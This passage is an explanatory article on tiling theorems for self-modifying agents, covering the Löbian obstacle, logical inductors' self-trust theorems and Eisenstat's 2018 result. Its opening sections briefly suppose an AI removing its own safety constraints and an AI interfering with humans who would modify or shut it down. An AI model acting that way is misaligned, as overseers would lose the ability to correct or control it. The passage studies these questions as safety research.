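# Tiling theorems for bounded agents under logical uncertainty

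## What a tiling theorem is meant to show

A tiling theorem gives conditions under which an agent that can rewrite its own program or build a successor has no reason to drop its goals or its way of making decisions. The name comes from mosaics, because the same pattern repeats from each version of the agent to the next, as a tile repeats across a plane. The subject belongs to agent foundations, the part of AI safety research that uses logic and probability to study idealised decision-makers. Much of the work has come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and from people who once worked there.

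The early results concerned agents that prove theorems about their successors. Since about 2015, interest has moved towards bounded agents, which have limited computing time. A bounded agent cannot work out everything that follows from its beliefs, so it assigns probabilities even to mathematical statements and to its own future behaviour. It has to decide whether to modify its later self without knowing what that self will do.

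Abram Demski, a former MIRI researcher, gives the safety motive for tiling theorems in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024). He argues that if an AI system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its makers are in effect fighting it and must make sure the chance never comes. It seems wiser to build safeguards that the system would itself keep, even if nobody plans to let it modify itself.

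### Trustor and trustee

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) divides an agent into agent-moments, each being the agent at the time of a single decision. The trustor is an agent-moment that could modify another, and the trustee is the one it could modify. The trustor trusts the trustee if, given the opportunity, the trustor does not prefer to modify the trustee. A set of properties tiles if the earlier moments of an agent with those properties trust the later ones with respect to modifications that could remove the properties.

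Trust in this sense is relative to a list of possible modifications. An agent may be content with its successor when the only alternative is a random scramble of the code, but want to change it when offered a better search algorithm. This trust is also weak, because an agent that is exactly indifferent between leaving its successor alone and rewriting it counts as trusting it. A theorem of this kind therefore shows that the agent has no incentive to rewrite its successor, but does not rule out that it will.

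Some well-known decision rules fail even this weak test. Suppose an agent wants to deter its partners from breaking a contract by threatening a punishment that would also harm the agent itself. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they bring about, and punishing after a breach would bring the agent only harm, so the agent will not do it. Partners who understand the agent know this. Before any breach, the same agent would choose to modify itself into one that does punish. Evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be, has the same problem. Demski and colleagues regard this as a kind of inconsistency in a decision theory, since an agent that follows the theory has reason to replace it.

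A desirable property rarely tiles by itself. For example, a designer might argue that a system will keep a rule against deceiving its operators because it picks actions by expected utility and deception scores badly. This argument depends on how the system picks actions, so if the next version might pick them differently, the argument covers only one rewrite. Every property that a tiling argument uses must therefore tile as well, and in practice theorists ask whether a whole abstract design tiles. The design can leave out details such as the hardware, as long as the hardware runs the software faithfully.

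These definitions allow the trustor and the trustee to be different agents. If the trustor is a human and the trustee is an AI, the question is when people can justifiably leave the AI's decisions alone, which is one way to state the alignment problem. Reversing the roles raises the question of corrigibility, or whether an AI would want to interfere with a human who comes to modify it or shut it down. Demski and colleagues hope to reach both cases eventually, but concede that tiling theorems are a long way from offering significant practical advice. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski adds that he can imagine researchers completely solving the problem for agents with limited computation and still learning little about when humans should trust AI, because that work mainly concerns AI systems whose values are already specified.

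### Trusting what one cannot predict

A trustor that could foresee every action of the trustee would only have to approve or refuse each one, but chess shows why such foresight is usually out of reach. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Anyone who sets out to write a program stronger than themselves therefore gives up the ability to predict its moves. But according to *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, the more we believe in a program's strength, the surer we are that it will win and the less sure we are of its next move.

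Deep Blue's programmers had to run it without knowing what moves it would make against Kasparov, but they knew how it searched the tree of possible games. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* says this gave them an abstract but well-justified belief that the machine was trying to win and was going about it effectively.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, then working with MIRI, required tiling results to satisfy the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, which says that a theorem must allow for a trustor that cannot predict what the trustee will do. The trustor has to base its trust on general facts about the trustee. A formal proof may therefore refer to the trustee's actions only inside quantifiers, in statements such as "whatever action the trustee takes will have passed a certain test".

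A reader commenting on Arbital correctly objected that a person with enough paper could carry out Deep Blue's program by hand and obtain every move. Only a lack of time prevents the trustor from predicting perfectly, so the principle applies only to bounded agents, not agents with unlimited computation.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff began with agents that act only on proof. Yudkowsky (2013) announced their paper in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describing it as a model of agents whose decision systems approve the construction of highly similar agents. The most straightforward version of the model runs into a difficulty they named the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

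Löb's theorem concerns formal systems strong enough to do arithmetic. Suppose that such a system, T, proves the sentence "if T proves S, then S is true". Then T already proves S. In symbols, with □S for "T proves S":

if T ⊢ (□S → S), then T ⊢ S.

T can thus prove "if T proves S, then S" only when it already proves S. In the most familiar case, S is "0 = 1" and the conditional amounts to "T is consistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

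*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows the consequences in a small model. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component, the suggester, may propose another action, but must supply a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least that of the fallback. The agent checks the proof and, if it is valid, takes the action. Anyone who believes that T proves only truths can see that this agent does at least as well, in expectation, as its fallback. The proposed action may also be to rewrite the agent into a successor of the same design, which would also rely on T.

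1. To approve the rewrite, the agent needs a proof in T that the successor will do at least as well as the successor's own fallback, whatever it observes.
2. The agent can read the successor's code. From the code it can prove that the successor will either take the fallback or take some action for which it has found a valid proof. It does not know which action that will be.
3. The agent must now get from "the successor will have a proof that its action is good enough" to "the action is good enough". For this it needs □S → S for every sentence S of the form "on this observation, this action is at least as good as the fallback".
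4. By Löb's theorem, T proves all those conditionals only if it proves all those sentences outright. It would then prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, the disastrous ones included. A sound T proves no such thing, and the approval fails.

The designers accepted the agent because they trusted T. The agent, which uses T, cannot repeat their argument about its own successor.

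One solution is to give each successor weaker axioms. Let T0 be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Form T1 by adding the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 by adding the same assumption about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5, but after seven rewrites the agent uses T0 and can't approve another successor this way. Fallenstein and Soares see more promise in an endless sequence of sound theories. Each theory proves that whatever the next one proves is true, but only for a restricted class of statements, such as that the AI does not destroy the world up to time t, for every t. Within that class, an agent can justify rewrites indefinitely.

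An agent can also trust its successor too much. Suppose an agent's only goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when. It reasons that waiting is harmless, because its next self will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. Each later self reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent confined to ZFC avoids the paradox only because it cannot trust its successor and so presses the button now. A satisfactory tiling theorem has to let an agent trust its successor without bringing the paradox back.

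### From proofs to probabilities

In April 2013 the researcher Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not carry over directly to probabilistic reasoning. The usual proof relies on the fact that a system that proves a sentence can also prove that the sentence is provable. A probabilistic reasoner has only an approximate version of this property. If it gives a sentence probability at least 1 − a, it can be almost certain that this probability is at least 1 − a − b, where b can be arbitrarily small but not zero. The last stage of Löb's proof requires b to be exactly zero, so the proof fails for a probabilistic reasoner.

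A probabilistic Löb's theorem also has a direct counterexample. Let F be a contradiction. A system that can prove that the probabilities of F and not-F sum to one can prove that F is improbable. It can therefore prove "if F is highly probable, F is true", because a conditional with a false premise is trivially true. If the theorem held, the system would have to prove F, which is absurd.

This removed an objection to self-trust but gave no reason for it. Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong offered no positive tiling result. Neither did the theory that prompted the remark, a probabilistic logic by Paul Christiano and others in which a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), which announced the theory, cautioned that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone had made the theory computable and worked through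 how a self-modifying agent would use it. Fallenstein and Soares add that one of Christiano's probabilistic systems falls into almost the same form of the procrastination paradox as proof-based systems do. Using probability is therefore not enough to make self-trust safe. Demski still came to prefer the probabilistic approach because he thought its results could be strong enough and require less suspicious-looking solutions.

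Reflective oracles, a later construction by Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Benja Fallenstein, let probabilistic agents model themselves. The construction requires that a computation can look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself, which no real machine can do.

### Logical uncertainty

A realistic theory has to handle logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not had time to compute. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) introduces the idea with the 10^100th digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one in ten. The definition of π settles the answer, and we are unsure only because nobody has the computing power to find it. Demski thinks "computational uncertainty" would have been a clearer name.

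Mathematicians often assign such probabilities. For example, before checking a large number N for divisors, they can give it a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime, which is about one in 230 for a number near 10^100.

Standard probability theory does not allow these judgements. Its rules give equivalent statements equal probability, and given the axioms of arithmetic, every theorem is equivalent to a trivial truth. Every theorem therefore gets probability one, including the correct statement about the distant digit. An agent that obeyed these rules would be logically omniscient, meaning that it would know every logical consequence of its beliefs at once. It could learn from new evidence but not from further thought. Yuan stresses that people change their minds about mathematics just by thinking longer. Logical inductors give a theory of beliefs that change in this way. They assign probabilities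 that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit without limit.

An agent's own later choice resembles the distant digit. The agent's code and future observations determine the choice, but in general the agent can learn the output of a long computation only by running it. If it had time to do that now, it could make the decision now. Its later self will also have made new observations and will often have more computing time. Arbital gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player cannot foresee what it will think, but it takes the minute because it expects to spend it trying to win. The Vingean principle thus applies within a single agent when it reasons about its later self.

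The agent also uses this ignorance to compare its options. For each available action a, it considers what utility to expect if "I do a" is true. Demski and colleagues point out that this supposition is neither a contradiction nor a tautology as long as the agent does not already know the details of its own policy.

### Chronology, 2013 to 2026

- March to June 2013: Christiano and others presented their probabilistic logic, Armstrong made the remark about Löb's theorem, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff published their paper on tiling agents.
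- May 2014: Fallenstein and Soares described the partial solutions for proof-based agents. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, showed that certain agents of this type can tile in environments with a specific causal structure.
- January 2015: Soares presented *Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work has appeared.
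- September 2016: Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues released *Logical Induction*, which introduced logical inductors.
- June and August 2018: two posts, *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard* and *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, took the problem to bounded agents. Sam Eisenstat supplied a limited tiling result for a decision theory based on logical induction. After that the entries in LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* index almost cease until 2024.
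- November 2024: Demski advertised for collaborators, and knew of nobody else among past tiling researchers who was still working on the problem.
- March 2025: Demski, Hsia and Rapoport dated the paper with their theorems for updateless agents, which Demski had drafted in 2024.
- Later in 2025: Demski published *Communication & Trust*. Demski (2026), in *Understanding Trust project update*, calls it an incremental improvement. The earlier paper had treated self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are certain, and the new one gave every action some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation.
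- 2026: *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) weakened an assumption of the updateless theorems to allow for errors of estimation whose running average goes to zero. Demski meanwhile took up a question about two logical inductors, which MATS's *Abram Demski* page, on the site of a research mentorship programme, sets out. One inductor stands for human scientific and philosophical progress and the other for the progress of AI, and Demski asks when one should trust the other.

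## What a logical inductor believes about its own future beliefs

Before a bounded agent can leave decisions to its later self, it needs reason to expect that self to judge well. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) gave a computable way to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences and proved that a reasoner who uses it comes to trust its own later probabilities. In their proofs, they treat probabilities as market prices and show that a reasoner without the property being proved would lose unlimited money to some simple betting strategy.

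### The market and the criterion

The deductive process releases a finite list of proven sentences on each day n, and each list includes the one before. In the standard example, day n's list holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The output of a long computation may not appear on the list for an enormous number of days.

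Every day, the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents on day n, written Pₙ(φ) = 0.75, represents a probability of 75%. The reasoner must buy and sell shares at these prices.

A trader is a strategy for betting against the prices. Each day, it takes the date and all prices through that day and returns an order, such as "buy three shares of φ and sell two of ψ". If φ is priced at 40 cents and ψ at 30, this order costs 60 cents. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to produce day n's order is at most polynomial in n. A trader can work without any mathematical knowledge. For example, one might only compare the prices of φ and "not not φ", buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other.

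Orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a trader could exploit sentences like χ, which states that the price of χ today is below 50 cents, by buying χ at any price below 50 cents and selling it at any other price. The trader would profit either way, because χ would be true and its shares worth $1 whenever the trader bought, and χ would be false and its shares worthless whenever the trader sold. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there. In effect, traders see prices only to limited precision.

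A trader's cash and shares on day n have a value under each way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the sentences released by then and the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and labellings, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a market that meets it is a logical inductor.

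For example, suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process releases the sentence on day t. Before day t, some labellings make the sentence false, and under those the trader has lost 50 cents a day. From day t onwards, every share is worth $1. The trader never risked more than 50t cents, and its profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

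A trader can profit even from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", the shares are together worth at least $10, even if the axioms can prove neither φ nor ψ.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm runs through all efficiently computable traders, puts each on a budget, and combines them into one trader, giving less weight to later ones. Each day n, it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so the trader's total gain stays below a dollar. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because the trader's orders are continuous. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its designers offer it as a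 theoretical standard.

The criterion forces an inductor to learn patterns long before proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but runs for a very long time on large inputs, and let φₙ be the sentence "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2". A trader that buys φₙ whenever it costs less than 95 cents eventually makes at least 5 cents on each share. The criterion doesn't allow this to go on forever, so Pₙ(φₙ), the price of φₙ on day n, must approach 1, however late the proofs come. The results about self-trust also describe the price on day n of the nth item in a sequence, where the items are sentences or quantities that some program can write down quickly.

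### Numbers not yet computed

To have beliefs about its later prices, an inductor must handle numbers as well as sentences. It does this with logically uncertain variables, which are formulas that each provably pick out exactly one number, such as the output of a given program or "1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 otherwise". The formula determines the value, but the inductor may not have had time to find it. For simplicity, the theory covers values between 0 and 1.

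The inductor's expectation of such a variable X on day n comes from the prices of n sentences about how large X is:

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n−1)/n)].

On day 4, for instance, the thresholds are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. If the four prices are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the expectation is their average, 0.55. The estimate becomes finer each day.

A logical inductor's market is computable, so its price for φ on day 1,000 is the output of a definite program. On day 10 the inductor cannot finish running that program, but it can have an expectation of the output.

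A deferral function f sets how far ahead the later self is by mapping each day n to a later day f(n), such as n + 30 or 2ⁿ. The value f(n) must be computable in time polynomial in f(n) itself, so that a trader who bets on day n can recognise day f(n) when it comes. From here on, m is short for f(n).

### The self-trust theorems

In the formulas below, ≈ means that the difference between the two sides goes to zero as n grows. The most basic result, expected future expectations, covers any efficiently computable sequence of variables Xₙ:

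Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ)).

Today's expectation of a quantity equals today's expectation of what the inductor will expect on day m. For sentences this becomes the theorem of no expected net update:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ)).

A logical inductor does not price a sentence at 30 cents while expecting its price next month to be 60 cents. Ordinary probability theory has the same rule for evidence. A detective who is certain that tomorrow's evidence will convince her of Miss Scarlet's guilt should be convinced already. A logical inductor follows the rule even when its beliefs will change only through further thought.

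A trader could profit if the rule failed. Suppose on infinitely many days φₙ costs at least 7 cents less than its expected later price. The trader can combine small holdings in sentences of the form "Pₘ(φₙ) is greater than i/n" into a bundle that pays out almost exactly the later price.

1. On day n, the trader buys a share of φₙ, sells the bundle, and is 7 cents ahead.
2. On day m, the later price has become the current price. Logical inductors learn to know their own current prices almost exactly, so the bundle now costs nearly the same as φₙ.
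3. The trader sells its share, buys back the bundle, and keeps about 7 cents. It never has to find out whether φₙ is true.

If the trader holds only one such pair at a time, it can never be down by more than about a dollar, and it gains without limit by repeating the trade. If φₙ costs too much instead, the trader does the reverse. Garrabrant and colleagues derive the result from a more general theorem that when a combination of shares will always reach some price, the inductor learns to price it at about that level by day n.

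No expected net update is a weak kind of trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner who gives φ a probability of one half and is sure that its later self will work out whether φ is true and then believe the opposite. The later probability will be 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. The expected later probability is therefore one half, as the theorem requires, yet this reasoner plainly should not defer to its later self.

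The conditional form of the theorem rules this out. Let wₘ be a weight between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the prices up to day m, by a rule that some program can write down efficiently. Then:

Eₙ(Xₙ × wₘ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ) × wₘ).

The weight can pick out the cases in which the later probability is high, and the two sides must agree within those cases. They disagree in the perverse example, where a weight that picks out later probabilities near 1 makes the left side 0, because φ is false in all those cases, while the right side is one half.

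The self-trust theorem follows with one particular weight. Write Ind(x > p) for a number that is 0 when x is at most p, rises in a straight line as x goes from p to p + δ, and is 1 from there on. The width δ can be as small as you like but not zero. The theorem states:

Eₙ(1(φₙ) × Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > p)) ≳ p × Eₙ(Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > p)).

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise, and ≳ means that any shortfall on the left goes to zero. The inequality follows from the conditional theorem, with 1(φₙ) as Xₙ and Ind as the weight. The left side is then about equal to the expectation of Pₘ(φₙ) × Ind. Since Ind is zero unless the later price is above p, that expectation is at least p times the expectation of Ind.

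Dividing both sides by the expectation of Ind means, roughly, that if the inductor learned it would later give φ a probability above p, it would now give φ a probability of at least about p, even if its current probability for φ is low. Philosophers study a closely related condition called total trust.

### An example with numbers

Suppose φ concerns the output of a long computation, and that the inductor will have made some progress on it in 30 days. Today it assigns the probabilities in the second column to the three prices φ might have then.

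| Price of φ next month | Probability today of that price | Probability today of that price with φ true | The same, for a reasoner without self-trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The expected price next month is 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.62. The theorem of no expected net update implies that φ should cost 62 cents today. If φ cost 55 cents, the trader described above would make its 7 cents.

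The conditional theorem determines each entry in the third column. The three prices are far enough apart that a continuous weight can isolate any one of them, so φ must be true in 90% of the cases where next month's price is 0.90, in 50% of those where it is 0.50, and so on.

The last column also adds up to 0.62, so it too satisfies no expected net update. But this reasoner thinks φ would be true in only 24% of the cases where its later self is 90% confident, and certainly true whenever its later self is less confident. The self-trust theorem excludes these beliefs. With p = 0.8 and δ = 0.05, the weight is 1 in the top row and 0 in the others, so the theorem requires at least 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40 in the top row. The third column meets this requirement with 0.45, but the last column has only 0.12.

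The theorems allow errors on any particular day, but over an infinite sequence of such cases the errors converge to zero.

### Why the Löbian obstacle does not arise

Fallenstein and Soares's agents got stuck because they needed to prove "if my successor proves S, then S is true". Garrabrant and colleagues present self-trust as a replacement for that principle, with high confidence instead of proof.

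To trust its future beliefs, a logical inductor only has to price sentences today as if its later prices were right on average. It does not have to prove that they are right. If it will later be 95% confident in each of many sentences, it can accept that about one in twenty will be false. Mathematicians prove the self-trust theorem about the inductor from outside, and the inductor does not have to derive the theorem to trust its later prices.

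A consistent proof-based system can't prove "if I prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", since that would prove its own consistency. The matching claim for a logical inductor is about cases where it later gives "0 = 1" a probability above 95%. The probability it assigns to such cases goes to zero, so both sides of the self-trust formula do too, and the theorem yields no proof of consistency.

An inductor can still come to trust its axioms a great deal. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, an inductor over it becomes nearly certain by day n that no proof of a contradiction has fewer than g(n) symbols, for any computable function g, however fast it grows. It can learn to trust stronger theories in the same way, including ZFC set theory if that is consistent. Proof-based agents could approve successors by moving to ever weaker axioms, but an inductor can gain this trust without weakening its axioms. Its probability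 that Peano arithmetic is consistent, with no limit on proof length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms cannot settle that question.

Sentences about their own later prices could still cause trouble. Let φₙ state that its own price on day m will be below 0.5. Given that this price will be at least 0.5, the inductor should conclude that φₙ is false. Self-trust with a sharp threshold would instead require it to give φₙ a probability of at least 0.5, so that form of self-trust is false. The sloping weight avoids the conflict. By day m the price is so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. Given only that the later price will be extremely close to 0.5, the inductor gives φₙ a probability of about 0.5, but given that the price will be exactly 0.5, it gives φₙ a probability near zero.

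This limited precision resembles the gap Armstrong found in the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, where a reasoner knows its own probabilities only approximately. Garrabrant and colleagues say the inductor handles such paradoxes successfully because the traders are continuous, and they suspect that other bounded reasoners could use the same method.

### What tiling still requires

These theorems come closest to tiling when the later self makes a simple purchase. Let Xₙ be the value of a bundle of goods, and suppose the later self will buy the bundle for 70 cents if it then expects it to be worth more. By the conditional theorem, today's inductor expects the bundles its later self buys to be worth at least about 70 cents on average. It has no reason, judging by that average, to forbid the purchases.

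For most decisions, an agent also has to estimate what each available action would lead to, including the actions it will not take. Bets on what would follow from an untaken action may never be settled, so the market has little basis for correcting a wrong estimate. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about such counterfactuals. A logical inductor also has no goals and no way to choose how to divide its computing time among questions. Eisenstat's 2018 tiling result therefore has to combine self-trust with a decision rule.

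The theorems also apply only to an inductor and later stages of itself. The trader's profit depended on this, because the same market set the prices of φₙ and the bundle on day m. If the agent builds a successor with a different market, the two sets of prices need not agree. The successor might report one minus the original inductor's price for every sentence. Its prices would be just as computable, but the original inductor would be right to distrust them. The original might learn from experience that some other successor is reliable, but the self-trust theorems don't guarantee this. A tiling theorem has to cover successors with different markets, since an agent that can rewrite itself can also replace its market.

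Every result here holds only in the limit. Someone could set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, and the market would still satisfy the criterion, because a finite number of bad days can't give any trader unlimited profit. So these theorems give no assurance to an agent whose one important decision falls on day 23. No program can calculate, for every provable sentence, how long its price will take to come close to 1.

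## The 2018 tiling theorem for a logical-inductor agent

Sam Eisenstat's theorem concerns an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose between two actions every day. Under one substantial assumption, the agent eventually sees nothing to gain from letting a simple program choose in its place for a few days. The write-up, which LessWrong's index dates to 14 June 2018, is by a forum user called Diffractor, who credits the theorem to Eisenstat and lists nine obstacles to a more general theorem, found largely by altering parts of the proof and seeing which step fails.

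### The decision problem

On each day t the agent takes action 0 or action 1. A utility function U assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the whole infinite sequence of actions. The computation of U includes the world's response to the actions, so the agent's uncertainty is about the output of a long computation. U must be computable and continuous. Continuity means that for any margin of error, some finite number of initial actions determines the utility to within that margin. Later actions therefore matter less and less, much as they do for an agent that discounts the future.

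Here h stands for the actions taken so far, and "own" stands for the actions the agent will later choose by its usual rule. Then U(h, 1, own) is the utility if the agent takes action 1 today and follows its usual rule afterward. The agent can't calculate this utility, because "own" depends on prices that the inductor has not yet set. But the utility is a logically uncertain variable of the kind described in the previous section, so the inductor has an expectation for it.

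An ordinary logical inductor may not price these variables well, because its traders may not be able to find the ones for the real history. After 30 days there are more than a billion possible histories, each with its own sentences about utility. The real history depends on the inductor's past prices, which can take far longer to compute than a trader is allowed to run. The theorem therefore uses a modified inductor that gives every trader the list of past actions.

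The utility also needs rescaling. Suppose U is the sum of 2⁻ᵗ over all days t on which the agent takes action 1. The days from 11 onward can contribute less than 0.001 in total, so an agent that takes action 0 on all of them does almost as well as one that takes action 1 on all of them. This difference shrinks to zero as the starting day gets later. Without rescaling, a theorem about asymptotic equality would therefore hold for any agent, however bad its choices.

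To prevent this, let δ(t) be an efficiently computable number at least as large as the biggest change in U that actions from day t onwards could make. For any string of actions s that might replace the agent's next choices, define:

V(h, s, own) = (U(h, s, own) − U(h, own) + δ(t)) / 2δ(t).

V lies between 0 and 1, and the agent's own choices score exactly 1/2. In the example, if the agent would always take action 1, a single wrong action scores 1/4, whether on day 11 or day 1,000, and taking action 0 forever scores 0. Diffractor's formula subtracts in the opposite order and uses a baseline that changes with the option being evaluated. Under that formula, worse actions would score higher, so the proof needs the form above.

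The decision rule is to take action 0 if Eₜ(V(h, 0, own)) ≥ Eₜ(V(h, 1, own)), and action 1 otherwise.

### The starting assumption

The agent can refer to today's action by a description, "the action this agent takes on day t", written A(t). It can also use the plain name, 0 or 1, of the action its rule picks, written name A(t). Both refer to the same action, but a bounded reasoner can value them differently, just as it can give different probabilities to equivalent sentences.

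The theorem assumes that the two values converge. It also assumes this for pasts that never happened. Let h′ be the history h with up to c of the latest actions changed, where c is a fixed number. For every such h′:

Eₜ(V(h′, own)) ≈ Eₜ(V(h′, name A(t), own)).

Here A(t) is the action the agent's rule would pick after the past h′. If the agent values that action at 0.7, it must also value "whatever I choose" at about 0.7. For each of the 2ᶜ ways to fill in the last c actions, some efficiently computable function must bound how slowly the two values converge.

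For the real history, the assumption is plausible in most environments. If "whatever I choose" were priced below the action the agent then takes, a trader could buy the first, sell the second and profit once the agent acts. The assumption is harder to justify for changed histories, because a logical inductor gets little feedback on actions it doesn't take. The theorem still assumes that it values its choices consistently after a short run of such actions. Diffractor describes this requirement as limited off-policy competence, where "off-policy" means departing from what the agent would normally do.

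### The theorem and its proof

Let B be any efficiently computable program that takes the date and returns an action. B might always return 1, or return 1 only on days whose number is prime. The theorem states that, under the starting assumption:

Eₜ(V(h, own)) ≳ Eₜ(V(h, B(t), B(t+1), …, B(t+c), own)).

As t grows, the rescaled gain the agent expects from handing its next c + 1 choices to B either goes to zero or is negative. The agent takes over again after B finishes, so the theorem covers only temporary replacement.

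The proof begins with a single day.

1. By the starting assumption, the agent values its own choices about the same as taking name A(t) today and then continuing as usual.
2. By the decision rule, name A(t) scores at least as well as name B(t), since the rule picked the better of the two actions.
3. Traders can run B quickly enough to find out which action B(t) is. The name and the description are provably equal, so their expectations converge, and the agent values its own choices at least about as highly as letting B choose today.

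To extend this to two days, the proof moves to tomorrow's expectations, applies the decision rule there, and moves back.

1. By the self-trust theorems, today's expectation of V(h, B(t), own) is about equal to today's expectation of what the inductor will expect tomorrow.
2. Within tomorrow's expectation, replace B(t) by its name and write "own" as "A(t+1), then own". These changes only restate the same quantity.
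3. Replace A(t+1) by its name. This uses the starting assumption for a changed past, because B chose yesterday's action (the one for day t) and the agent might have chosen differently.
4. By tomorrow's decision rule, name A(t+1) scores at least as well as name B(t+1).
5. Restore the descriptions of B's actions and use the self-trust theorem again to return to today's expectation. Letting B choose today is therefore at least about as good as letting it choose both today and tomorrow.

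Together with the result for one day, this shows that the agent's own choices are at least about as good as two days of B. Each repetition of the argument adds a day. After c additions, the changed past would be longer than the starting assumption allows, so the proof stops. Letting c grow with time doesn't work, because the number of approximate equalities would grow too, and they might not all become accurate soon enough.

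The agent only needs to know that whatever action it takes tomorrow will have passed the test in step 4. It never has to predict the action itself, so the proof satisfies the Vingean principle with respect to the agent's later self.

Diffractor admits not checking one part rigorously. Two expectations of the same quantity under different descriptions will converge, but today's inductor must also expect them to be close tomorrow. Diffractor argues that they must converge at some known rate, such as 1/t, because otherwise a trader could make unlimited money from the difference. This is doubtful, because the logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee a particular rate.

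The gap looks repairable without one. From some day on, the sentence "tomorrow's two estimates will differ by less than 0.01" is always true, and running the market for another day would prove it. The inductor therefore learns to price such sentences near 1 in advance, as it learns patterns in the outputs of slow programs. The same is true for every smaller margin, so the theorem also seems not to need the assumed bound on the rate of convergence, as long as c is fixed.

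### Rivals that react to prices

B's actions can depend on the date but not on anything the agent learns. The proof needs this restriction whenever it replaces B's actions with their names, because traders must be able to compute the actions in advance.

Suppose instead that B takes action 1 tomorrow only if tomorrow's market prices a certain sentence above 50 cents. Today's inductor doesn't have that price, so it can't determine which action B will take, and the proof fails. A program that examines its environment causes a similar problem if predicting the program requires simulating the whole environment.

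The theorem therefore excludes most successors an agent would have reason to consider. An improved version of the agent, with a better search method or a different market, would be about as hard to predict as the agent itself. Diffractor thinks an agent that trusts only what it can simulate in advance avoids almost all the hard parts of tiling.

The agent doesn't need to know today what it will do tomorrow, but the proof still requires its later self to replace "whatever I choose" with a particular action at every step. Diffractor suspects that no proof that repeatedly compares individual actions in this way will be general enough.

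### A later self that has forgotten

The agent described so far has an exact record of its past actions. A more realistic agent might remember only its most recent actions and describe the rest as "whatever I would have chosen". If it remembers d − 1 actions exactly, the induction reaches only about d − 1 steps, even if the starting assumption holds for a much larger c.

Suppose the agent remembers only the last two actions and considers letting B choose for five days. By the fifth day, the agent will have forgotten B's earliest choices. It will assume that it acted as it normally would on those days, and so will evaluate a history in which B took over later than it really did. Today's agent can't use that later estimate to judge the plan, because it knows the estimate is for a different sequence of actions.

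The self-trust theorems don't help here, because they compare estimates of the same quantity. In general, a later self's opinion is a reliable guide only if the later self still has the present self's relevant information.

An agent could avoid storing the whole record by defining its past through its chain of successors. Each program in the chain would pick the next, and the nth action would be the one the nth program chose. This definition would remain correct after a rewrite because it doesn't assume that the original program made every choice.

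### An environment that punishes the predicted action

An environment could simulate the agent each day and give a reward of 0 if the real action matches the simulated one and 1 if it does not. The agent would always match its simulation, so it would learn to expect 0 from "whatever I choose".

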